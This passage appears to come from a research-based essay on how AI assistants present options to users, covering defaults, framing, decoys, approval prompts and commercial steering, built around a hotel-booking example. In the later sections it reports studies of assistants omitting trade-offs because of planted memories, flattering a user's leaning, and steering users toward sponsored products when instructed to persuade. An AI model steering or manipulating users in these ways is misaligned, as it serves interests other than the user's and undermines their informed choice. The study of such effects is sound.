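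About 15% of the time, though, the person didn't decide. They combined the options or said they didn't know, and the agent almost always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment, but with an average certainty of only 3.82. One in nine ended with the person describing obstacles or frustration.

People who received more requests for decisions also reported more doubt at the end. Those who received one standard deviation more requests reported about a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt, after adjusting for age, gender and initial doubt. This was the only one of 32 associations between the agent's behaviour and later outcomes that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

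The trial assigned people to the two groups at random, so it can show that the agent caused some of the difference between the groups, but not that the requests caused the doubt. Requests weren't assigned at random, because the agent asked again when people hesitated. Indecisive people therefore got more requests, and they may have ended up more doubtful whatever the agent did. Measuring doubt at the start only partly corrects for this, since two people with the same initial score can differ in how hard they find the later decisions.

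The association is also uncertain because it rests on 107 people and roughly halved when the researchers left out the day with the most requests. It was weaker and not statistically significant in the smaller study, and it had disappeared at the one-month follow-up. A better test would have the agent choose at random, whenever someone hesitates, between asking again and accepting the answer.

Even so, it seems sensible to follow Nepal and colleagues, who suggest asking for each decision once and treating "I'm not sure" or a wish to decide later as an answer. If a traveller replies to the hotel menu with "either's fine", they don't care much which hotel they get, so the assistant should book Near and tell them. If the reply is "let me think", the assistant should give the deadline for the rooms and stop asking. One reminder before the deadline is reasonable because it gives the traveller a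 last chance to act.

The case for asking once is weaker when the assistant needs permission. A user who answers "I'm not sure" has not authorised a non-refundable payment, so the assistant still has to wait, but it can wait without repeating the question.

### Prompts that people stop reading

When requests are easy to approve, repetition causes a different problem, because people may stop reading them, which psychologists call habituation. OpenAI warns of this, and it may be why many developers in Wu and colleagues' survey approved some actions without looking closely. But the survey doesn't show that they paid less attention as prompts accumulated, and some may have had good reason to trust the actions they approved.

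If attention does fall, asking about every action can catch fewer mistakes than asking selectively. Suppose a user reads 90% of prompts when they are rare but only 30% when every action needs approval. Asking about every action then gives the user a chance to catch 30% of serious mistakes. If the riskiest tenth of actions contains 80% of the serious mistakes, asking only about those gives the user a chance to catch 72%. These figures are invented, but selective asking does better whenever the assistant identifies dangerous actions well enough that the user's closer attention makes up for the mistakes it doesn't ask about.

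Habituation also reduces the value of menus. A user who has answered dozens of trivial questions may start tapping hotels at random, and if they do so more than 11% of the time, the two-hotel menu is worth less than booking Near. Besides the interruption cost of 8, an unnecessary question about pillows makes the user's next answer less reliable, so an assistant that weighs each question separately will tend to ask too many.

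### Rules for size, grouping and timing

| Rule | Support |
|---|---|
| Offer fewer options to people who don't know the market, and more to people who know what they want. | Fairly strong: both meta-analyses point this way, though mostly for sets much larger than three. |
| Describe each option by the few features likely to decide the choice. | Moderate: the direct experiments are small, but research on complexity agrees with them. |
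| In a chat, start with two or three options and a button for more. | Weak for the exact number, which depends on assumed costs and error rates. |
| Ask related questions together, unless the first answer will probably make the others unnecessary. | Weak: this rests on a calculation. |
| Ask about the goal before starting a long task. | Moderate: agents' results in long tasks support it, as *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* reports. |
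| Avoid asking when the user is in a hurry, if the decision can wait. | Moderate: experiments on time pressure support it, but they are small. |
| Ask for each decision once, and accept "I'm not sure". | Weak to moderate: one study found an association, in career planning. |
| Keep approval prompts for actions that could do serious harm. | Moderate: developers report approving without looking, but the gain from fewer prompts is an inference. |

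## Marking a recommendation or setting a default

When the assistant shows the traveller all three hotels, it can present them as equals or draw attention to its best guess, Near. It could label Near as recommended, tick it in advance, or promise to book it unless the user objects. People often call any of these a default, but they ask different things of the user:

| Presentation | What the user does to get Near | If the user never replies |
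|---|---|---|
| Unmarked list | Picks it from three equal buttons | No booking |
| Marked option | Picks the button labelled "recommended" | No booking |
| Preselected option | Presses "confirm", with Near already ticked | No booking |
| Default on silence | Nothing | The assistant books Near at the deadline |

Only the last is strictly a default. Most experiments on defaults test a pre-ticked answer or a rule that applies to people who don't respond, so they are weaker evidence about a "recommended" label.

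### Why people stay with a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three proposed causes. The simplest is effort, since keeping the default takes less work than changing it. A label on one of three equal buttons saves no taps, but it can save mental effort, because the user can ask whether Near is good enough instead of comparing all three hotels. If only physical effort mattered, the label would have little effect, a ticked box would have slightly more, and a default that applies when the user doesn't reply would have the most.

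People may also read a default as advice from whoever set it. If so, an explicit recommendation could work about as well as a pre-ticked box, and its influence should depend on how much people trust its source. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever set them.

The remaining explanation is that the default becomes a reference point. People compare the alternatives with what they already seem to have, and they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A user who reads "I'm holding the room by the venue for you" may see choosing Quiet as losing a short walk, even if switching is free. A free hold on one room could therefore influence the choice more than a label would. Holding all three rooms would avoid this.

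Whether the influence is a problem depends partly on its cause. A user who follows good advice benefits from the assistant's knowledge, but one who keeps Near because changing it is a nuisance may end up in a hotel they would have rejected after a moment's thought.

### Retirement savings

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed its retirement savings plan in April 1998. Until then, employees had to sign up to join. After the change, the company enrolled new employees automatically, paying 3% of their salary into a low-risk money market fund. These employees could leave the plan or change the rate or fund at any time.

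After 3 to 15 months on the job, 86% of employees hired after the change belonged to the plan, compared with 37% of those hired in the year before it. A year later, still only 49% of the earlier group belonged.

The default also affected how people saved. About 61% of the new employees had both the default rate and the default fund, a combination that only 1% of earlier employees had chosen. Many would probably have done better with a higher rate, since the company added 50% to the first 6% of salary that an employee saved, once they had been there a year. Most of those on the default 3% would otherwise have saved nothing, but Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of new employees would have joined the plan anyway and chosen a different rate.

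Delay explains part of this. Over the first 15 months, the share of automatically enrolled savers who kept both default settings fell from 92% to 57%. But hardly anyone left the plan after the first month, which suggests that most were content to save but slow to change the settings.

There is also good evidence that some employees took the default as advice. People hired before the change had to choose their own fund whenever they joined the plan. Of these employees, those who joined after the company introduced the default were much more likely to choose the money market fund than those who had joined earlier. They had no default to keep, so neither effort nor a reference point of their own easily explains the difference. An assistant could give unintended advice in the same way if it ticked Near only because its form required a choice.

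### Consent and organ donation

A well-known 2003 study of defaults by Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state and to decide whether to be organ donors. When the state counted everyone as a donor unless they objected, 82% chose to donate. When people had to opt in, 42% did. With no default, 79% did.

Changing the answer took one click, so physical effort can't explain much of the gap. Making donation the default barely raised agreement above the 79% who chose it unprompted, while the opposite default almost halved it. Perhaps people who object to donation hold firmer views than people who would agree if asked. If hotel choices work similarly, a traveller who sleeps badly will reject Near whatever the assistant ticks, but one with a mild preference for a lower price may not bother to change the default.

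Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Consent averaged about 15% in the four countries with an opt-in default and 98% in the seven with an opt-out default (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024, *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*). The 98% includes everyone who never objected, but the difference in actual donors was far smaller. After allowing for other differences between countries, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people with an opt-out default and 14.1 without it.

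Even that difference may not be due to the default. Dallacker and colleagues tracked donation in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales before and after the switch to an opt-out default. Donation was already rising, and the switch did not raise it further. Their best estimate was that the odds of donation fell by 1.7%, with a range from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. *Crowding out effects of opt-out defaults*, which covers countries that switched between 2000 and 2023, reports a small, statistically insignificant increase in deceased donors.

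Hospitals still need trained staff, and doctors often need the family's permission. A default can therefore greatly change the recorded choices without much improving the result people wanted. Likewise, if the developer of a booking assistant preselects Near, more users might confirm it without any more of them liking their hotel.

### How large the effects are

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results from 73,675 people. On average, defaults shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in yes-or-no decisions. Of the 58 effects, 46 were significantly positive, two significantly negative and ten not significant. Effects were larger for consumer choices, which would include hotels.

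The 27-point figure is the difference between two opposite defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues excluded comparisons between a default and a free choice, so the figure probably overstates the effect of preselecting an option in a list that had none selected. In the organ donation experiment, consent rates under the two defaults differed by 40 points, but the rate under the opt-out default was only 3 points from the rate under a free choice.

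They also had two coders rate how strongly each study was likely to trigger each cause. Effects were larger where the default implied advice or looked like the status quo. Effort made no detectable difference, but few of the studies varied it much. Outside these studies, effort can vary a great deal. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, and later required a notarised statement.

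Defaults are a kind of nudge, a change in how choices are presented that doesn't remove options or noticeably alter their cost. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues replied that this was far too high because, as with choice overload, striking results are easier to publish. When they combined several statistical models of this bias, the average fell to 0.04, with a range from 0 to 0.14.

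The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its evidence about defaults supports. For nudges that give people information, the corrected estimate was zero, with strong evidence against an average effect. For changes to the structure of a choice, the category closest to defaults, the correction lowered the estimate from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43. The data for this category fitted an average effect about as well as no average effect.

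Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the correction, whose models assume that the true effects of nudges spread symmetrically around their average. Since 91% of the observed effects were positive, an average near zero implies that researchers left many negative results unpublished. But the same pattern could arise if most nudges do little and a few do a lot, with hardly any negative results to leave unpublished. Using a method that doesn't assume symmetry, Replication Index estimates an average effect of 0.37 for the positive results.

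That is a fair objection to treating 0.04 as settled, but 0.37 doesn't replace it as a forecast because it leaves out the nudges that backfired. The average of only the positive effects would be above zero even if the effects were spread evenly around zero. Both sides accept that effects vary widely, so any single average is a poor guide to a particular design. The dispute continues. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) corrected for the same bias in research on climate nudges and reached the conclusion in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

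None of this casts doubt on the retirement result, because bias in what journals publish can't have moved enrolment at one company from 37% to 86%. It may, however, help explain why the best-known examples are so dramatic. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) notes that more recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects. A developer should therefore measure how marking an option affects what users choose in their own product.

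### When users click through

Suppose a share d of users take the marked hotel without thinking, and everyone else picks their ideal one. Near is worth 67 on average to the first group. With 23 subtracted for interrupting and reading, the three-hotel menu is worth:

(1 − d) × 100 + d × 67 − 23 = 77 − 33d

The menu's value falls to 67, the same as simply booking Near, when d is about 0.30. If 60% of users click through, the menu is worth only 57, because most of them have been interrupted to get the hotel the assistant would have booked anyway.

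The formula slightly undervalues the menu, because people who click through may not read about the other hotels. If they skip that reading and save its 10 points, the menu is worth 77 − 23d and stays ahead until d reaches about 0.43.

Half of users want Near anyway, so the share who pick it when it is marked is 0.5 + 0.5d. d reaches the 30% limit when 65% of users pick Near.

For AI assistants, evidence on such rates is thin. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use AI agents for long tasks. One, a computational neuroscientist whose agent sometimes set out possible decisions with its reasons, reported following its top recommendation 80% of the time. This is one person's estimate of their own behaviour, and it doesn't show how much the recommendation affected their choices. d is 0.6 if they would have chosen the same option half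 the time without the recommendation, but zero if they would have chosen it 80% of the time anyway.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses two methods to separate agreement from influence. If people decide before seeing the advice, researchers can count how often those who disagreed with it changed their minds. If they don't, researchers can compare people who saw the advice with a group who didn't. A hotel assistant could show an unmarked list to a random tenth of its users and see how much less often they choose Near. The paper also separates correct from incorrect advice, which matters because following correct advice isn't a failure.

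Ordinary conversation records are less useful. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) found that assistants offered options, places to buy or conditional preferences in 52 of 67 shopping conversations, but the records seldom showed what the user decided.

Clicking through also makes the answer less informative. If everyone picked carefully, a user who chose Near would certainly care most about closeness. With d at 0.30, the chance that they do is only 77%. A user who rejects the recommendation and picks Quiet still gives a clear answer. An assistant that remembers choices should therefore give less weight to an accepted recommendation than to a rejected one.

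An "accept all" button makes this worse. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) notes that most commercial AI writing tools let people accept suggestions in a batch. If a travel assistant did the same with a flight, a hotel and a taxi, a user could accept all three with one careless tap.

### The order of the options

The order of a list can influence the user's choice even when no option is marked as recommended. Someone who reads down a list of hotels and stops at the first acceptable one will favour those near the top. Someone listening to a voice assistant can't look back, so they may remember the last hotel best. Survey designers have long worried about both effects, though neither is necessarily strong with only three short options.

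If a share d of users take whichever hotel comes first, putting Near first has the same value as marking it, 77 − 33d. A random order is worth 77 − 40d, because those users get a hotel worth 60 on average. Putting the best guess first is therefore better for them. But with a random order, the developer can measure how much position matters by comparing how often people choose Near in each position. If the assistant sorts by price and says so, users at least know that first place isn't a recommendation.

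If the assistant recommends Near aloud and then describes two more hotels, the listener may have lost track of Near by the end. It could instead list all three briefly and finish with "I'd suggest the one by the venue." A listener who wants to compare them may still need the list on a screen.

### When to mark an option

Marking Near helps users who wouldn't have compared the hotels anyway, but it may also tempt others to stop comparing. Suppose a share c of users would pick at random from an unmarked list, which makes that list worth 77 − 40c. The mark raises what those users get from 60 to 67. If a share d of users take Near without comparing once it is marked, the mark is worthwhile when d is less than about 1.2 times c. For example, if 20% would have picked at random, the assistant should mark Near only if no more than about 24% would then take it without comparing.

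That margin widens as the assistant becomes more confident. If the chance that the user cares most about closeness rises from 50% to 65%, the limit rises from 24% to about 34%. But at 65%, booking Near without asking would work about as well. A mark is therefore most useful when the assistant is fairly confident but still needs the user's confirmation, for instance because the room is non-refundable.

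The assistant's expertise is a separate reason to mark an option. It may know that builders are working beside Quiet, or that the last bus to Cheap leaves before the conference dinner ends, which almost any traveller would want to know. But it has no such advantage in judging whether this traveller would give up an hour's sleep for a shorter walk. When the uncertainty is about preferences, the assistant can label the three hotels "shortest walk", "quietest" and "cheapest", which helps the traveller choose without ranking them.

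When the stakes are higher, there is more reason to ask, but a misleading mark also does more harm. If all the hotel values were ten times as large, the menu would be better than booking Near as long as fewer than 93% of users clicked through. Each extra 10% who did so would lower the menu's average value by 33 points, instead of about 3. For a medical treatment or a job offer, where the choice should depend on the user's own values, an unmarked list with clear descriptions is usually safer.

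A neutral list is also better if the developer earns more from one hotel than from another, since users can't tell whether a mark reflects their interests or a sponsor's. A booking site's interests can also shape the recommendation less visibly. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, cite experiments suggesting that AI agents are more easily swayed than people by how options are presented. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to follow a pre-filled choice depends on the wording around it. An assistant might therefore recommend Near because the site had already ticked it. Before marking anything, the assistant could remove the site's labels and ordering, then compare the hotels.

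When an assistant marks an option as recommended, it should give a reason the user can check. "Recommended: four minutes' walk from the venue" lets a traveller who cares about price see that the advice isn't meant for them, which they couldn't tell from "Recommended for you".

Acting on a default when the user doesn't reply needs stronger justification than marking a recommendation, because the user may never have seen the default. It does ensure that people who don't reply still get a hotel. Suppose 10% never answer, and having no hotel is worth nothing to them. A menu without a default is then worth 67, while one that books Near at the deadline is worth about 74. This gain is a good reason to set a default when the user has asked for a booking, the room is refundable, and the message gives the deadline. Silence is much weaker permission for a nonrefundable payment.

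Standing defaults need even more care, because over half of the automatically enrolled savers still had every default setting after 15 months. If an assistant saves "closest hotel" as a rule for all trips, it could keep booking hotels near the venue long after the traveller has started to prefer somewhere quiet. The assistant should mention the rule each time it applies it and include a button to change it.

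## Describing and comparing the options

Even if an assistant marks none of the three hotels as recommended, its descriptions can push the traveller towards Near. "Four minutes from the venue" and "opposite a bar that closes at 2 am" may both be true of Near, and a traveller who reads only the first may choose differently from one who reads only the second. Rewording a fact can also change a choice, as can adding or removing other options. Some of these effects are well supported, but the most famous effect of adding an option appears mostly when people choose from tables of numbers.

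### Gains and losses

Framing means describing the same option in different words or against different comparisons, which can change what people choose. In the standard example, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this version, 72% chose the certain programme. Another group read that 400 people would die for certain under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme, although the outcomes were the same.

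In 1982 McNeil and colleagues found a similar effect with a medical decision. They gave patients, doctors and students figures for two lung cancer treatments. Surgery offered better long-term survival, but 10 of every 100 patients died during it or soon after, while everyone survived radiation treatment. When the figures were given as numbers of survivors, 18% of people preferred radiation, compared with 44% when they were given as numbers of deaths. The wording influenced doctors about as much as it did patients.

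Later researchers have reproduced the disease result many times, though often with a smaller gap. In a 2014 project, Klein and colleagues repeated it in 36 samples and found an effect about half the original size. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) cites a 1998 meta-analysis in which the effect was reliable but its size depended on the task.

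More information may weaken the effect. Chandramouli and Gernand gave 198 students four problems like the disease one and let them open up to four cards with details such as cost and timing. When students opened at most one card, their choices differed by 19 percentage points between gain and loss wording. When they opened more, there was no clear difference. But the cards may not explain the change, because students chose how many to open, and the gain problems came first and covered different topics from the loss problems.

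Part of the original gap may come from what each version leaves out. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400. An assistant can avoid this by stating both outcomes, as in "90 of every 100 patients survive the operation and 10 die." For a hotel with two rates, it can write "£140 with free cancellation, £125 without" instead of calling the £15 difference a discount for paying early or a fee for flexibility.

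### Adding a worse option

Suppose the assistant adds Near's annexe to the menu, at £155 a night and six minutes from the venue. Near is both cheaper, at £140, and closer, at four minutes. Quiet is 25 minutes away, so it doesn't beat the annexe on both counts. In 1982 Huber, Payne and Puto reported that adding an option like the annexe, now called a decoy, raised the share of people who chose the option that beat it. This is odd, because an option that almost nobody wants shouldn't make another one more popular.

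The decoy effect became a favourite of textbooks and popular books. In one well-known classroom example, a decoy raised the share choosing a magazine subscription from 32% to 84%. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, failed to reproduce that result, and then found that the effect depended heavily on how they described the options:

| Description of the options | Tests with a significant decoy effect |
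|---|---|
| Numbers only | 4 of 5 |
| Numbers with pictures or words | 2 of 5 |
| At least one feature that people could see, taste or read about without a number | 0 of 27 |

One experiment compared numerical ratings with images by having people choose between televisions that differed in price and picture quality. When quality was a rating out of ten, adding a decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57%. When people saw a sample image instead, the share fell from 53% to 35%, although a much larger repeat with images found no effect in either direction. In another experiment, people chose between hotel rooms, with prices in dollars and photographs of the decor. The share choosing the nicer room was 70% without a decoy and 67% with one.

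*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 91 further attempts, only 11 of which produced a reliable effect. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect can't appear if people don't notice that the decoy is worse, or if they already strongly prefer one of the other options. That is a fair defence of the original finding, but it also implies that the effect will be uncommon in shops, where people often have strong preferences or miss such details.

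Some later studies have found a decoy effect. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) describes three online experiments in which people chose from scatterplots. Two gave good evidence of the effect and one was inconclusive. *Preferential Attraction Effects with Visual Stimuli* (2022) helps reconcile these results with the earlier failures by showing that the effect is large when a picture displays numbers, as a graph does, but very rare with photographs or real objects. The effect seems to depend on whether people can read exact amounts and see at once that one option is worse on all of them.

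A short table of prices, minutes and ratings makes hotels easier to compare, but decoys also work best in that format. If adding the annexe moved a tenth of all users from Quiet to Near, and those users cared most about quiet, each would get a hotel worth 30 instead of 100. The menu would lose 7 points on average, plus 5 for reading about the annexe. An assistant that chooses options by their expected utility of selection would leave the annexe out.

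A bad option described in ordinary prose may have the opposite effect and put people off similar options, which psychologists call repulsion. Frederick and colleagues offered people Penta Water or Volvic Spring Water, and 70% chose Volvic. When they added "Duck Fart Spring Water", Volvic's share fell to 52%. *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* also links less numerical descriptions to weaker or reversed decoy effects. An assistant that presents options without a table therefore still can't assume an inferior one is harmless.

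### The pull of the middle

In 1989, Simonson described the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it lies between two others. In the best-known demonstration, which he published with Tversky in 1992, people split evenly between a camera at $170 and a better one at $240. When the researchers added a third at $470, 57% chose the $240 camera and 22% the cheapest. Among people who chose one of the original two, the $240 camera's share rose from half to 72%. In his 1989 experiments, Simonson also found that the effect was stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others, as a traveller claiming expenses might.

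The compromise effect probably depends less on numbers than the decoy effect does. People can tell from photographs which of three rooms is plainest and which is grandest, so they can find the middle one without a table of figures. But the large replication efforts of 2014 concerned decoys, so it is harder to say how strong the compromise effect would be in a realistic chat menu.

Choosing the middle option can be sensible for someone who knows nothing about the market. If a shop stocks cameras at three prices, the middle price is some guide to what similar buyers want. This reasoning fails when an assistant has just made up the range. A user who asks for a website and sees "basic, standard and premium" plans may assume the standard one is normal, but the assistant could have made the same plan look basic by inventing two larger ones.

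An assistant should describe what each plan includes instead of where it ranks, and add an extreme option only if some users would want it. It can also give the real range, for example "hotels within half an hour of the venue cost £90 to £310 tonight". A traveller then doesn't have to rely only on a £300 suite to judge whether £140 is moderate.

### One serious option and two weak ones

Even without any of these effects, an assistant can make the user's decision for them by putting all its effort into one option. For example, a tenant asks for help replying to a rent increase, and the assistant writes a careful counter-offer, a one-line refusal and an angry rant. Nearly everyone will send the counter-offer, so the assistant has made the decision, although the tenant appears to have chosen.

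In the hotel example, if the assistant offers Near, a dormitory bed and a £600 suite, every user might pick Near. The menu would then be worth 44, which is 67 for the booking minus 23 for interrupting the user and making them read the options. Booking Near and telling the user would be worth nearly 67 and would be more honest about who chose.

Before offering options, the assistant can try to describe, for each one, a plausible user who would prefer it. If it can't do this for an option, it should improve or drop that option. If only one option remains, the assistant should act on it and tell the user what it chose or, if it needs permission, ask the user to approve that option.

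### When an assistant writes the descriptions

Several recent experiments have tested how people respond to text from language models. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) comes closest to the conference traveller's situation. Its 529 participants said what they wanted in a hotel or an instant coffee, then chose from four options that met those wishes about equally well. Two of the four had an environmental advantage, which was a certificate for the hotels and greener packaging for the coffees. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote two sentences about each option.

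| What the text said about the greener options | Share choosing one of them |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the environment | 51% |
| Named the certificate or packaging | 54% |
| Described its benefits | 69% |
| Said that other customers had chosen it for this reason | 67% |

People found the choice easier when the text described benefits, and they were just as satisfied with it. An assistant therefore can't rely on satisfaction ratings to tell whether its wording influenced a choice.

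The effect would probably be smaller on a real booking site, because Halimeh and colleagues hid prices, ratings and brands, which left people with little else to base their choice on. The benefit wording also went beyond the facts. One text said that a hotel's certificate meant it was "helping preserve the planet for generations to come", a much larger claim than having a certificate. The model also had no booking records, so it wrote about other guests' choices from a list of hotel features and user preferences.

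Wording can also influence political choices. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to change US defence spending. Chatbots that presented the issue in terms of particular values changed people's budgets, compared with a neutral chatbot. Some people held more firmly to their original preference when those values clashed with their own.

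The evidence about wording is less direct in medicine. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, gave medical exam questions to 162 people who reported medical training or experience. Reading a model's analysis raised their accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%, but in 2.81% of cases they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. One participant abandoned a correct answer about a patient with earwax because the analysis raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss. Cheng and colleagues attribute such changes partly to wording, but the analyses also contained new arguments and some errors, so the experiment can't show how much the wording mattered.

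Uneven detail is a more ordinary problem. An assistant that has already settled on Near may write three lines about it and half a line about each of the others. It may also favour the option the user is leaning towards. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), researchers asked people which way they were leaning on a decision, then had some of them discuss it with a chatbot. One version of the chatbot had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning. If a travel assistant behaved the same way, a traveller who mentioned that Near looks nice might hear less about the bar.

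Stored memories can lead an assistant to omit the comparison. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured how often assistants told users which option to take without explaining the trade-off. With a neutral memory, they did so in at most 3% of answers. The rate was higher when the memory suggested that the user liked brief answers, and highest when it contained a planted preference. A user who once asked for shorter emails might not realise that the assistant left out the quiet hotel's advantages because of that request.

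Some hotels also have more reviews for the assistant to summarise than others. *Soft Deception by Design*, a set of slides on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, reports that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves, especially for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. But *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) found that four older models changed the tone of 14.5% to 34.5% of electronics reviews, most often from positive to neutral. If the direction of the change varies, a developer can't fix the problem by telling a model to be less enthusiastic. The assistant should give the number of reviews and some actual complaints.

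Changes in tone can have a large effect on buyers. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment by the same team in which people said they would buy a product 84% of the time after reading a model's summary and 52% of the time after reading the original review. But the experiment had only 70 participants, and the researchers deliberately picked summaries that had changed the tone drastically, so typical summaries would have less effect.

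Criticism seems to influence people more than praise. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people AI summaries and customer reviews of four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even when the summaries had influenced them more. Negative summaries changed opinions more than positive ones, so an assistant that mentions a drawback of Quiet should also mention one each for Near and Cheap.

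Framing can also affect a language model when the model does the choosing. Chandramouli and Gernand gave six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same kind of problems they gave the students. Without extra information, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the options were worded as losses. The models answered without a reasoning step, and Chandramouli and Gernand cite another 2026 study in which reasoning models were not sensitive to framing. These results are a reason for an assistant to reduce hotels' advertising to plain facts before it decides which hotels to show, though they don't predict how a traveller will respond to a list of options.

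### The hotel menu, rewritten

Here is a bad menu for the conference traveller:

> 1. Near: fantastic location! £140, four minutes from your first session, with a superb breakfast and happy guests.
> 2. Near's annexe: £155, six minutes from the venue.
> 3. Quiet: 9 km out, and some guests found the rooms small.
> 4. Cheap: you'd lose two hours a day on the bus.

Even if every line is true, only Near gets any praise, and the menu leaves out that Quiet is quiet and what Cheap costs. The traveller can't easily compare a time of four minutes with a distance of 9 km. The annexe is worse than Near in both respects listed, so it serves only as a contrast to Near.

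A better version would be:

> These three have rooms, and you can cancel any of them free until 6 pm tomorrow.
>
> | | Near | Quiet | Cheap |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | Price per night | £140 | £140 | £80 |
> | Journey to the venue | 4 minutes on foot | 25 minutes by bus | 60 minutes by bus |
> | Reviews that mention noise | 18 of 60 | 1 of 55 | 1 of 6, too few to judge |
> | Main drawback | Bar opposite, open until 2 am | 50 minutes a day on the bus | 2 hours a day on the bus |

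The table now gives the same rows in the same units for each hotel, including a drawback, and the assistant says it doesn't know how noisy Cheap is. The table is numerical, but no hotel is worse than another on every row, so it contains no decoy.

### Would the choice survive a fair rewording?

The better menu still isn't neutral. Quiet has the middle journey time, which may attract some people to it. The assistant also chose to include a row for noise but not for breakfast. In *Self++*, a design framework for AI in virtual and augmented reality, Piumsomboon (2026) accepts that choosing what to show people is "itself a normative act" and asks that people be able to inspect and revise such choices.

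A more practical standard than neutrality is whether people would make the same choice after a fair rewording. The assistant's developer writes a second, equally reasonable description of the same facts, such as "42 of 60 reviews don't mention noise" for "18 of 60 reviews mention noise", and shows the two versions to different users. If about as many choose Near either way, the choice doesn't depend on this difference in wording. Chandramouli and Gernand did something similar with their models. They wrote a mirrored version of each problem and treated a gap of 10 percentage points or more as important if it was unlikely to be due to chance.

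The result is meaningful only if both wordings give the same information. Cheng and colleagues offer "70% of patients improve" and "30% of patients experience adverse effects" as two descriptions of identical data, but the statements aren't equivalent, because a patient can improve and also have side effects. Halimeh and colleagues' texts have the same problem. Choices of the greener options differed by 15 points between the text that named the advantage and the text that described its benefits, which is above the 10-point threshold. But someone who learned more from the second text had a reason to choose differently.

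When a user faces a serious choice, the assistant can show both wordings together without running an experiment. For example, it can give both the number of patients who survive an operation and the number who die, then let the user decide.

Switching choices also matters more for some users than for others. Someone who likes Near and Quiet equally might switch when the wording changes and lose nothing, but a light sleeper who switches to Near could lose three nights' sleep. The test also can't reveal a fact that both versions omit. If neither mentions that Near has steps at the entrance and no lift, a wheelchair user might pick it both times and be unable to get in.

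## Options that serve someone other than the user

In the hotel example so far, the assistant has had only the traveller's interests to consider. If its developer earns a commission on every booking at Near, the menu may serve the developer and the hotel instead. This is a form of steering, which means influencing a user's choice through the options a menu includes, their order, their wording or the questions it asks. Steering can happen by accident, but a commission gives the developer a reason to do it deliberately.

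Companies already sell advertising in AI products. Google extended adverts to its AI-written search summaries on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026 (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, *Just Ask for a Table*, 2026).

### Where an outside interest can enter

A commission on Near could affect five of the assistant's decisions:

- Finding options: it searches only hotels that pay commission, so Cheap never makes its list.
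- Choosing what to show: it finds all three hotels but leaves Cheap off the menu.
- Ordering the options: it puts Near first.
- Describing them: it mentions Near's breakfast and Quiet's bus ride, but not the bar opposite Near.
- Asking a question first: it opens with "Would you rather have a short walk or a gym?", which gives the traveller no chance to say that they sleep badly.

A suspicious traveller can check a slanted description against the hotel's reviews, but will find it much harder to notice that the assistant never looked for a certain hotel or never asked a certain question.

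Advertisers could also influence the model itself. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes an auction in which advertisers bid for influence over "brand-specific neurons", the parts of a network that affect how readily it recommends a brand. In the paper's tests, stronger interventions consistently made the brand more present in the model's answers. Such an auction could affect which options an assistant offers, their order and their wording, with no separate advert to label.

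### What persuasive text does to buyers

The best evidence on how people respond comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 regular eBook readers each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The researchers made a random fifth of the titles "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which searched the catalogue and showed suggestions in a swipeable row.

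| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
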